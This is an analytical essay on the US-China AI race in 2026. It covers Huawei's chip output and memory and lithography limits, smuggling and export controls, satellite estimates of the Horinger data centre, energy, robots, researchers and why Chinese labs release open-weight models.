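The shortage in 2026 is mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips that are stacked and placed next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on what CXMT and XMC can make, what smugglers can bring in, and slower memory that suits fewer tasks.

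Another constraint is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. American and allied controls keep the best lithography machines away from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips. As a result, SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030, because China's own advanced machines will probably not be ready before then. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Central European research institute CEIAS, also identifies lithography and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

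Huawei's designers can compensate by using bigger pieces of silicon, but a bigger piece is more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws are scattered evenly, the share of pieces without one is

e^(−*dA*),

where *A* is the area of the piece and *d* is the number of flaws per unit of area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets 70% of its small phone chips right, at 137 square millimetres each, would get only 12% right at 800 square millimetres, about the largest size possible. Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack two layers of circuits, which it calls LogicFolding. Both layers have to work, so at that flaw rate only about 1% of the largest stacks would. Huawei intends to practise on phones first and to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips, with much denser circuits, in 2028.

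If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply would raise the share to 11%. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

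Epoch AI's forecast relies on company roadmaps and analysts' estimates of factory capacity, which are unreliable, and forecasts of Chinese industry have often been too low. But the forecast would have to be very far off for Huawei to catch up by 2028, because even at the ends of its ranges most favorable to Huawei, Nvidia's output that year is more than 20 times Huawei's.

### The view from above

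Satellite photographs offer a partial check on these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the computers inside could use. They also looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as coloured ghost images where a fan had moved between exposures.

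Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings at Horinger were in use, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips. Together these chips have as much compute as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

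Horinger reached 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The world's largest data centre had 80,000 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 in early 2028, a level that an American site had passed by February 2025. The lag in data centre size would then grow from two years to three, unless bigger Chinese sites open in the meantime.

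DeepSeek reportedly plans one of these clusters, with 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but the cluster would only about equal Horinger.

### China has more compute than Huawei makes

Huawei's output understates China's compute, though it is often used as a stand-in for it. Chinese companies also have foreign chips, both legally bought and smuggled, as well as chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors and chips they rent in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count them all.

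| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal purchases are mostly older stock. China could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022. Nvidia then adapted to the rules by selling slightly weakened versions of its best chips until Washington banned those a year later, and after that the H20, which had much less arithmetic speed but excellent memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure understates their value, because an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model.

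ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which worked backwards from what China's models must need for training and use and also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk thinks its figure is very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. Without the rented chips, the estimate is about 1.8 million in China itself. That is 9% of the world total of 20 million that ChinaTalk uses, close to Epoch AI's 10%.

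Chip smuggling is hard to measure because the people involved hide it. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its evidence includes customs data, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers imported from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion exported to China.

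Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade. American authorities suspect it of sending some of the chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of the company.

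The rented chips are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. Many are in Southeast Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba. ChinaTalk thinks their distance from China makes them unsuitable for large training runs, but this seems doubtful, because a company could train a model entirely in one Malaysian data centre and send it back to China. The bigger drawback for Beijing is that if China began to pull ahead, Washington could press the owners to cut off their Chinese customers the same day.

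### What Washington and Beijing allow

The US has already begun to restrict China's access to rented chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold in units of processing power, which works out at only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. If officials enforce it well, China could lose access to much of the largest item in the table, although some buyers will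 presumably use other companies to conceal their identity.

American policy on direct sales, by contrast, has loosened. The best chips remain banned, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory, to approved Chinese customers. McGuire calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Shared among four companies, they would have allowed each to build a data centre nearly three times as large as the biggest then running.

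Almost none of this has happened, and for most of 2026 the main obstacle was Beijing. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Chinese officials then allowed imports only case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that they also made companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The American licences, according to Tom's Hardware, require companies to use the chips inside China, so a company that obeyed both governments would have few places to install them.

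By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips and did not say why or for how long.

McGuire had argued that Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. But when Beijing was offered better chips, it restricted those too. A simpler explanation is that it wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, even if their AI suffers for a few years.

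The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are worth about two-thirds of everything Huawei will make in 2026. A government that expected decisive AI within a year or two, and wanted to get it first, would hardly leave them in storage. Beijing may worry that Washington could track the chips or cut off support for them, but a country racing to be first would probably take that risk. The stored chips are some of the best evidence that China's leaders are not racing for decisive AI now.

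### Why the models are closer than the chips

A gap in chips can be turned into a gap in time. If the leader's compute multiplies by *g* each year and the follower has 1/*G* as much, the follower has today what the leader had *L* years ago, where *g* to the power *L* equals *G*. So

*L* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*).

With a tenfold gap and threefold yearly growth, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. But Epoch AI and CAISI estimate that Chinese models are only seven or eight months behind American ones. The lag seems longer for some skills, such as cyberattacks.

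Part of the explanation is that methods are improving along with chips. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, and Chinese and American developers learn of them at the same time. Useful compute then grows ninefold a year, and the lag from a tenfold gap falls to ln(10) ÷ ln(9) years, or about 12.5 months. For the sevenfold gap in national compute, it falls to under 11 months. Shared methods could therefore account for most of the difference, even if no Chinese company had ever copied an American model.

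Methods spread quickly. In 2017, Google published the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI said much less about how it built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but DeepSeek saw that it could be done and released a rival within about four months. This part of the explanation is well documented, since the papers and release dates are public.

Chinese developers have also become very good at saving compute. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to produce each word or piece of a word. The company put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, staff or the purchase of the chips. Outsiders can check the design because DeepSeek published the model, but they can't verify most of the cost figure. American developers can read about the same techniques and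 apply them to far more chips. Efficiency therefore better explains how Chinese companies manage with so little compute than why American companies haven't pulled further ahead.

The evidence on distillation is patchier. American companies can see suspicious patterns in their own customer records, but outsiders can't inspect those records. Even if every accusation is true, it is hard to say how many months the copying saved, because the accused companies also do excellent research themselves.

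Distillation and published research help a Chinese company only while somebody else is ahead. It can learn from a better American model how to build one nearly as good, but not how to build one that is two years better. If it drew level, it would lose this help and have to find the next improvements with its own chips and experiments. The seven-month lag therefore makes China look closer to taking a decisive lead than it is.

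### Putting the chips together

National totals can overstate China's disadvantage, because no single American company has all of America's chips. Suppose Beijing decided to build one model with as much of the country's compute as it could gather. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own soil. If the government took half and left the rest for banks, shops and chatbots, it would have 900,000. If splitting the work across different chips and sites wasted a third of that, the project would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s.

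A hypothetical American laboratory with 2 million H100-equivalents needs them for its customers and experiments as well as for training. If it can spare 30% for its next big model, it also has 600,000. On these numbers, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute could match one of that rival's best laboratories in a single training run.

This is the most serious reason not to dismiss China because of its chip shortage. But the comparison makes China look stronger than it is. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as all of China has. After the big training run, the American laboratory would still have more chips for running copies of its model and testing new ideas. China would also have set back its own technology industry, and customers who lost their cloud service would talk about it. Washington could respond by pooling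 American chips, though American companies would object and the arrangements might take months.

A pooled project could therefore catch up with the frontier for a while, but pooling alone would not put it far enough ahead to overpower everyone else.

### How a follower could still come first

Stealing an American model could close the gap in ability overnight. A model's weights are a file, and a trillion parameters at one byte each fit on a portable drive. Foreign spies have good reason to try, and American companies' defences are unproven against a determined government. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files on the company's AI hardware and software while secretly working with Chinese companies.

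But theft, though a likely route to near-parity, is unlikely to give China decisive AI. If China copied the best American model, the Americans would still have it, along with perhaps seven times as many chips to run it on and a better model in training. Theft could give China the lead only if the Americans were slow to use what they had, for example because they were still testing whether it was safe.

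A new method that needed much less compute would be more valuable because the Americans might not have it. By the formula above, a tenfold saving is worth 2.1 years of threefold annual growth in chips, so a Chinese laboratory would need to find a saving that large, and keep it secret, to wipe out a tenfold disadvantage. Developers with more chips can test more ideas, which gives the Americans better odds of finding such a method first, and Chinese companies have tended to publish their best work. If the secret got out, the Americans could use the method on far more chips. Nobody can put a reliable probability on a discovery like this, but it is the only one of these routes that could put China well ahead with the chips it has.

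An American slowdown could come from regulation, an accident, a collapse in investment or a deliberate pause for safety, such as the one Amodei has proposed. A pause of seven or eight months in training and releasing new models could let Chinese developers catch up in ability, but it would change the balance of chips much less. Even if American companies bought no more chips, a rival with a tenth as many would need about 2.1 years to catch up if it tripled its stock every year, and Huawei's output is expected to grow much more slowly than that after 2026. American companies could also keep building data centres while they paused training, and resume with a larger advantage in compute. A long halt to both training and building that left China free to continue would be more dangerous, but Washington would have to do nothing for years while it lost its lead.

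A war over Taiwan would cause a different kind of slowdown, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there. The war would hurt the United States badly, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Epoch AI also estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

Loosening export controls is the route Washington could most easily open or close. Three million H200s would more than double the compute in China and make a pooled project much more formidable, although three million H100-equivalents is only about seven weeks of Nvidia's production in 2026. Such sales could bring China close to the front, but could not put it far ahead unless Washington let it buy most of the world's supply. Selling China the most advanced lithography machines would matter more in the long run, because it could then make its own chips in quantity,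 and no later American president could take the machines back.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips, but did not resolve their dispute over AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump has already reversed American policy on the H200 once. Beijing could let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong at any time, which would add about a third to the compute in China within months. Doing so would be a sign that its leaders have begun to feel hurried.

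## Can energy, factories, robots and talent make up for the chip shortage?

Even if Beijing let in every chip now waiting in Hong Kong, China would have far less compute than the United States. China has more electricity, factories, robots and young engineers. These advantages probably won't make it the first to build decisive AI, though some analysts think they will make up for the missing chips. But once AI can run a factory, they could let China produce far more than the United States, even if its models are only second-best.

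### Electricity

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China is also adding capacity about ten times as fast. Its total capacity grew by 16.1% in 2025 to 3,890 gigawatts, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026), so it added about 540 gigawatts. American companies added 53 gigawatts that year and plan to add 86 in 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). More than 430 of China's new gigawatts were wind and solar, according to Xinhua's *Renewables account for over 60 pct of China's power capacity in 2025* (2026), and these generate nothing on a still night. But most of the planned American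 additions are also solar, wind or batteries.

Abundant power helps China because its AI chips use so much of it. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's system of 384 linked chips draws 559 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's standard rack, and uses about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. The gap is similar at Huawei's data centre in Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for Nvidia's rack.

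This inefficiency costs China little. Horinger's capital cost was about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Power in western provinces such as Gansu can cost as little as five cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Fortune (2026). At that price, each H100-equivalent uses about $920 of electricity a year, so even free electricity would barely change the cost of Chinese AI.

More electricity would not give China more chips. At Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, and China added that much capacity every two days in 2025. China could probably find the 48 gigawatts needed to run enough Huawei chips to match Nvidia's entire 2026 output, since that is only about 4% of its power stations' average output. But Huawei can't make anything like that many chips. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that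 Beijing is using cheap electricity as a strategic asset for its data centres. Cheap electricity can make up for the inefficiency of China's chips, but not for the shortage of them.

China also has trouble getting data centres and cheap power into the same place. Most data centres are still in and around eastern cities where power is in short supply, and the provinces run the grid largely separately, as Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies explains in Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. Even with discounted power, data centres in some western regions were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity in 2025.

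### Is America running out of power?

Electricity may matter more as a limit on the United States. OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" with China, though it would profit from the faster permits it is asking for. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls access to electricity "the binding constraint" on American compute and reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. Morgan Stanley analysts expect American data centres to be 44 gigawatts short of power between 2025 and 2028, according to The Daily Star.

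Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, except in China, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI*. Nvidia's 2026 chips could need about 18 gigawatts if they use power at the same rate as those in its standard rack, compared with about 30 gigawatts for all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

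But part of the problem is connecting data centres to the grid. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America already has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at Duke University estimated that about 100 gigawatts of data centres could join existing grids without new power stations if they cut their use when a grid is under most strain. Musk's own company has found enough power to run Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

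American companies can also get more out of the power they have. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, according to Epoch AI. If the American grid can't supply enough power, companies can build data centers in the Gulf states, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes are offering energy and capital to attract them.

A power shortage could therefore slow the growth of the American lead in compute. It would erase that lead only if most of the new chips stayed switched off for years while China got many more chips. Cheap electricity would help Beijing most after a large chip deal with Washington, because China could plug the chips in quickly.

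### Factories and minerals

China makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about 17%. China's share is much larger for some goods that matter in a war. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's batteries, and the Shenzhen company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones. Chinese plants also refine about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the small, powerful magnets inside electric motors, drones and missiles.

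Beijing can trade some of these advantages for compute. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers in America and Europe were halting production lines. In July Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a deal on magnets. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it depends on Chinese minerals.

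This is the most direct way any of China's advantages could ease the chip shortage. So far Beijing has gained only a little from it, because Washington still bans sales of the best chips and Beijing has turned away many of the others.

Each threat also gives other countries a reason to find another supplier. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, in July 2025, and the company's large new magnet factory is due to open in 2028. Beijing will therefore probably keep its hold on the magnet supply for several more years, which could be the most important ones for AI.

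American AI companies need other Chinese goods besides minerals. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the United States relies heavily on imported transformers, including Chinese ones, for its power stations and grid. If Beijing stopped the sale of Chinese transformers to the United States, American data centres would wait even longer for power.

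### Robots

Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American factories installed almost 38,500. By the federation's counts, China had about 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024 (*China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025) and the United States had 393,700 (*U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio*, 2025).

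Chinese industry is enormous, but it is not unusually automated because China also has far more factory workers. It has 166 robots for every 10,000 of them, fewer than the United States and far fewer than South Korea's 1,220, according to International Federation of Robotics figures republished by I-Connect007.

Most industrial robots are stationary arms that repeat a few programmed movements. A better language model does little for an arm that welds the same seam all day. Beijing hopes to change this with its latest robotics strategy, which directs AI research towards physical uses, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

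Humanoid robots would be more useful to a capable AI because they could, in principle, do any job that a person does by hand. The market research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, shipped more than 5,000, while American makers Tesla and Figure shipped about 150 each. These numbers are tiny beside a factory workforce of more than 100 million, and many of the robots went to laboratories, schools and trade shows. But if humanoids become useful workers, China already has companies that know how to make them in quantity.

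China still relies on foreign robots and parts. Foreign suppliers sold 45% of the industrial robots that China installed in 2025, up from 43% the year before, although Beijing has had a national robotics strategy for ten years. Some Chinese humanoids, including models from Unitree, run on small Nvidia computers, and several makers buy precision gears and screws from Japan or Europe. American export controls could therefore hold back China's robot production as well as its data centres, though a robot needs a much less advanced chip than a training cluster.

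### Do factories make the models better?

*Two Loops*, a March 2026 staff paper by Ngor Luong for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives the fullest account of how Chinese industry could help Chinese AI. Luong describes two cycles that strengthen each other.

The digital loop begins when a company such as Alibaba releases an open-weight model. Other developers download it, adapt it and publish the results, and Chinese laboratories build on the best versions. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use the adapted models and produce data that nobody could collect from the internet, such as thousands of pictures of faulty parts. Engineers use the data to improve the models, so more factories adopt them and produce more data.

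A small model that inspects parts on a production line can run on cheap hardware inside the factory. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones. American export controls mostly restrict the chips needed to train frontier models, so they would do little to stop China from using small models in its factories.

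The evidence for the digital cycle is fairly good. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in August 2025. By the end of that year, developers had published more than 100,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models on the site. The site's most downloaded model was a ByteDance adaptation of Qwen that writes captions for videos. However, a downloaded model does not send data back to its maker. Alibaba learns only from what its users choose to publish, which American developers can also read.

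Luong has much less evidence for the physical cycle. The main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved a little over 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. This shows that AI can be useful in a factory, but not that the factory's data improved any model used elsewhere. Luong also reports serious obstacles. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's best data was "fragmented and scattered", and a strict data security law makes it harder for companies to share data. Manufacturers presumably also don't want to share production data with competitors.

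China so far appears to trail the United States in AI adoption. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China were using AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China was weaker. American models received 93% of all visits to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. These figures mainly cover chatbots, and nobody seems to have comparable ones for factories.

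Even if the physical cycle works well, it may not produce the kind of AI that could be decisive, since a model trained on scratched phone cases gets better at finding scratches. Some Chinese scientists expect more from physical data. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, thinks language models must interact with the physical world to understand how it works. If he is right, China's two million factory robots might help it reach AGI with fewer chips. But the models closest to AGI today learned mostly from text, code and problems whose answers a computer can check, and American companies have the most compute for that kind of training.

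### Where the researchers are

Talented researchers can help build decisive AI directly, because better methods can substitute for extra chips. China trains more of these researchers than any other country. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the researchers it ranked in the world's top fifth, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Among the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

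More Chinese researchers may now be staying in China. A Hoover Institution study of some 200 people who worked on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. But most of those who had already settled in America have stayed there. Of 100 leading Chinese AI scientists who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment. So China's gains seem to come more from training new people than from luring back established ones. The Trump administration may be helping China through the $100,000 fee it introduced in September 2025 on new applications for the main US visa for skilled workers.

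Beijing has also begun to restrict China's AI workers. In 2025 American publications reported that DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and that officials had told AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese authorities began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. Such limits make it harder for rivals to hire these workers or learn their secrets. They could also discourage a Chinese scientist in California from going home, for fear of being unable to leave again.

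Good researchers have probably helped China more than energy, factories or robots have, because they made its models so efficient. But they still need chips to test their ideas. If AI takes over more of the research, chips will increasingly replace researchers, and China's large supply of graduates will be less of an advantage just as the race becomes most important.

### The race to build AI and the race to use it

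JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on using good ones everywhere. Either bet could succeed, depending on when AI can run physical production.

Before then, the race is to build better models, and a country would have to win it to get decisive AI first. Compute matters most in this race. China's other advantages help it stay close but don't give it an obvious way to pull ahead.

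Once models can direct robots, organise factories and guide untrained workers through difficult jobs, countries will also compete on how many robots and factories they have. Suppose American AI makes each robot 50% more productive than Chinese AI does, but China has five times as many robots. China's robots would then produce about 3.3 times as much as American ones (5 ÷ 1.5). A model seven months behind might be good enough to run a drone factory, and in a long war China could replace lost drones and ships much faster than the United States.

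The country leading in AI might not have to compete on output. If its AI could disable Chinese power stations and factories through cyberattacks, for example, the number of robots inside them would matter much less. China's industrial strength therefore helps it most if the American lead in models stays modest.

### How quickly could America rebuild?

If AI made American engineers and managers many times more productive, the United States might soon catch up in manufacturing. It has rebuilt its industry quickly before. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. But even then, with government money and wartime urgency, new plants took time to work well. Ford broke ground on its bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941. The plant finished only a few dozen aircraft in 1942 and did not reach its target of one an hour until 1944.

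Recent construction times vary widely. Tesla started building its Shanghai car factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from it that December. TSMC's first advanced chip factory in Arizona took from 2021 to late 2024 to reach production. Musk's xAI set up its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building.

AI could shorten design work, permit applications and staff training. Mines, refineries and the electricity grid would be harder to speed up. According to Yew and Wen, the International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years.

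Suppose China has *R* times as many robots as the United States, China's stock doubles every *D* years and the American stock doubles every *d* years. If *d* is shorter than *D*, America catches up after

log₂(*R*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*D*) years.

China has about 5.1 times as many robots as the United States, and its stock recently doubled in three years. If China kept up that pace and AI let the American stock double every year, the United States would catch up in about three and a half years. It would take about 17 months if the American stock doubled every six months, and 14 years if it doubled every two years. The American stock grew by only 3% in 2024, and at that rate it would take 23 years to double.

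This calculation favors the United States because it assumes that China's growth stays the same. If Chinese models are only seven months behind, Chinese factories should speed up soon after American ones do. They would also begin with more suppliers, more experienced workers and better access to magnets. An American AI lead of several years could overcome these advantages, but a lead of a few months probably could not.

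The United States could get help from its allies. Japan, South Korea and Germany installed roughly 91,000 industrial robots in 2025. Adding America's brings the total to about 130,000, little more than a third of China's, but some of the companies that supply China with robots are based in Japan and Germany. Magnets would remain a weak point, since almost every new robot needs them in its motors. Washington could at least begin to stockpile magnets now, for a small fraction of what American companies are spending on data centres.

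## What do openly released Chinese models reveal about the state's intentions?

Chinese developers have put many of their best models online for anyone to download. If a Chinese model seven months behind the frontier can run a drone factory in Shenzhen, it can also run one in Texas. A government bent on dominating other countries through AI would seem to have good reason to stop these releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could do so, through the law or by other means. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing allowed Moonshot to release Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

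### Who uses the models

In the year to July 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, more than any other country's share, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and that developers have made more than 200,000 adaptations of them. It also cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

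These figures exaggerate how far the models have spread among ordinary people. One company can download the same file hundreds of times while testing it, and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for low prices. The general public still overwhelmingly visited American chatbots in 2025. But developers matter because they build the products other people use. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, based a recent model on Qwen.

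### Five explanations

Chinese laboratories turned quickly to open models after the US government cut off their access to the best chips and OpenAI released ChatGPT, both within two months in late 2022. Many laboratories at first built on Meta's open models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. There are at least five explanations for why they now release their own, and each leads to different predictions.

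| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Companies want users, staff and investors | Openness varies by company and shrinks once customers will pay |
| Companies have too few chips to serve customers | Openness shrinks as chips become plentiful |
| The state wants foreigners to depend on China, or American firms to lose money | Officials press every leading developer to release its best models |
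| The state wants goodwill in poorer countries | Good models stay free, and friendly governments get extra help |
| The state tolerates openness without a plan | Officials interfere little until a model frightens them |

Companies' own accounts mostly support the commercial explanation. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, who works on strategy there, said the company realised it could give a model away and still earn money from related services. He also said Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter the US market. Webster adds that DeepSeek's fame showed other start-ups how to attract investors and talent.

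The shortage of chips supports the same conclusion. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's compute. A customer that runs Kimi on its own computers uses none of Moonshot's, which leaves Moonshot more compute for training its next model.

The larger companies, which have more chips and more paying customers, are less open. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Baidu has done the same with ERNIE 5.0. Alibaba has released most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as an online service. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release everything, and managers, who wanted the revenue. This pattern fits both explanations based on companies' interests. It is hard to reconcile with an order from Beijing to release models openly, because two of the country's biggest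 technology companies would be partly or wholly ignoring it.

Cheung and Wang nevertheless see a national strategy. They argue that published weights help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their hardware to a popular model. The weights also allow government offices, banks and the army to run models offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign supplier who could cut them off. These are real benefits for the Party, but it could get most of them without helping foreigners, by telling DeepSeek to give its weights to Huawei and the ministries.

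Proponents' best evidence for a plan to create dependence is an article co-written by Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor. He argues that countries which adopt open Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". The article expresses a professor's hopes rather than government policy, though officials may share them. An open model is also a poor tool for blackmail. If Indonesia's government runs Qwen on its own servers and then quarrels with Beijing, it will miss the next version but can keep the one it has. A closed Chinese service would give Beijing much more power over Indonesia.

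Beijing may well welcome the pressure that cheap Chinese models put on American companies. Webster suggests that leaders who resent the American chip controls may enjoy seeing Chinese companies undercut OpenAI and Anthropic. That would not mean they planned it.

Diplomacy explains the government's enthusiasm for open models better than it explains the companies' decisions to release them. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which promises to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries before Washington offered an alternative. An AI organisation costs less to run in one respect, because anyone can already download the models that are its main benefit to members.

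### An unsettled policy

Webster comes closest to the view that the state tolerates open models without a settled plan for them. When Xi called in Shanghai on 17 July for encouraging "open source and openness", many people took this as a decision in favour of open models. Webster notes that the phrase goes back to the 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have been thinking of today's language models. Xi listed openness first among four principles, but the second was to keep AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on having both development and security, even when the two conflict, so the speech did not settle whether the state will favour open models.

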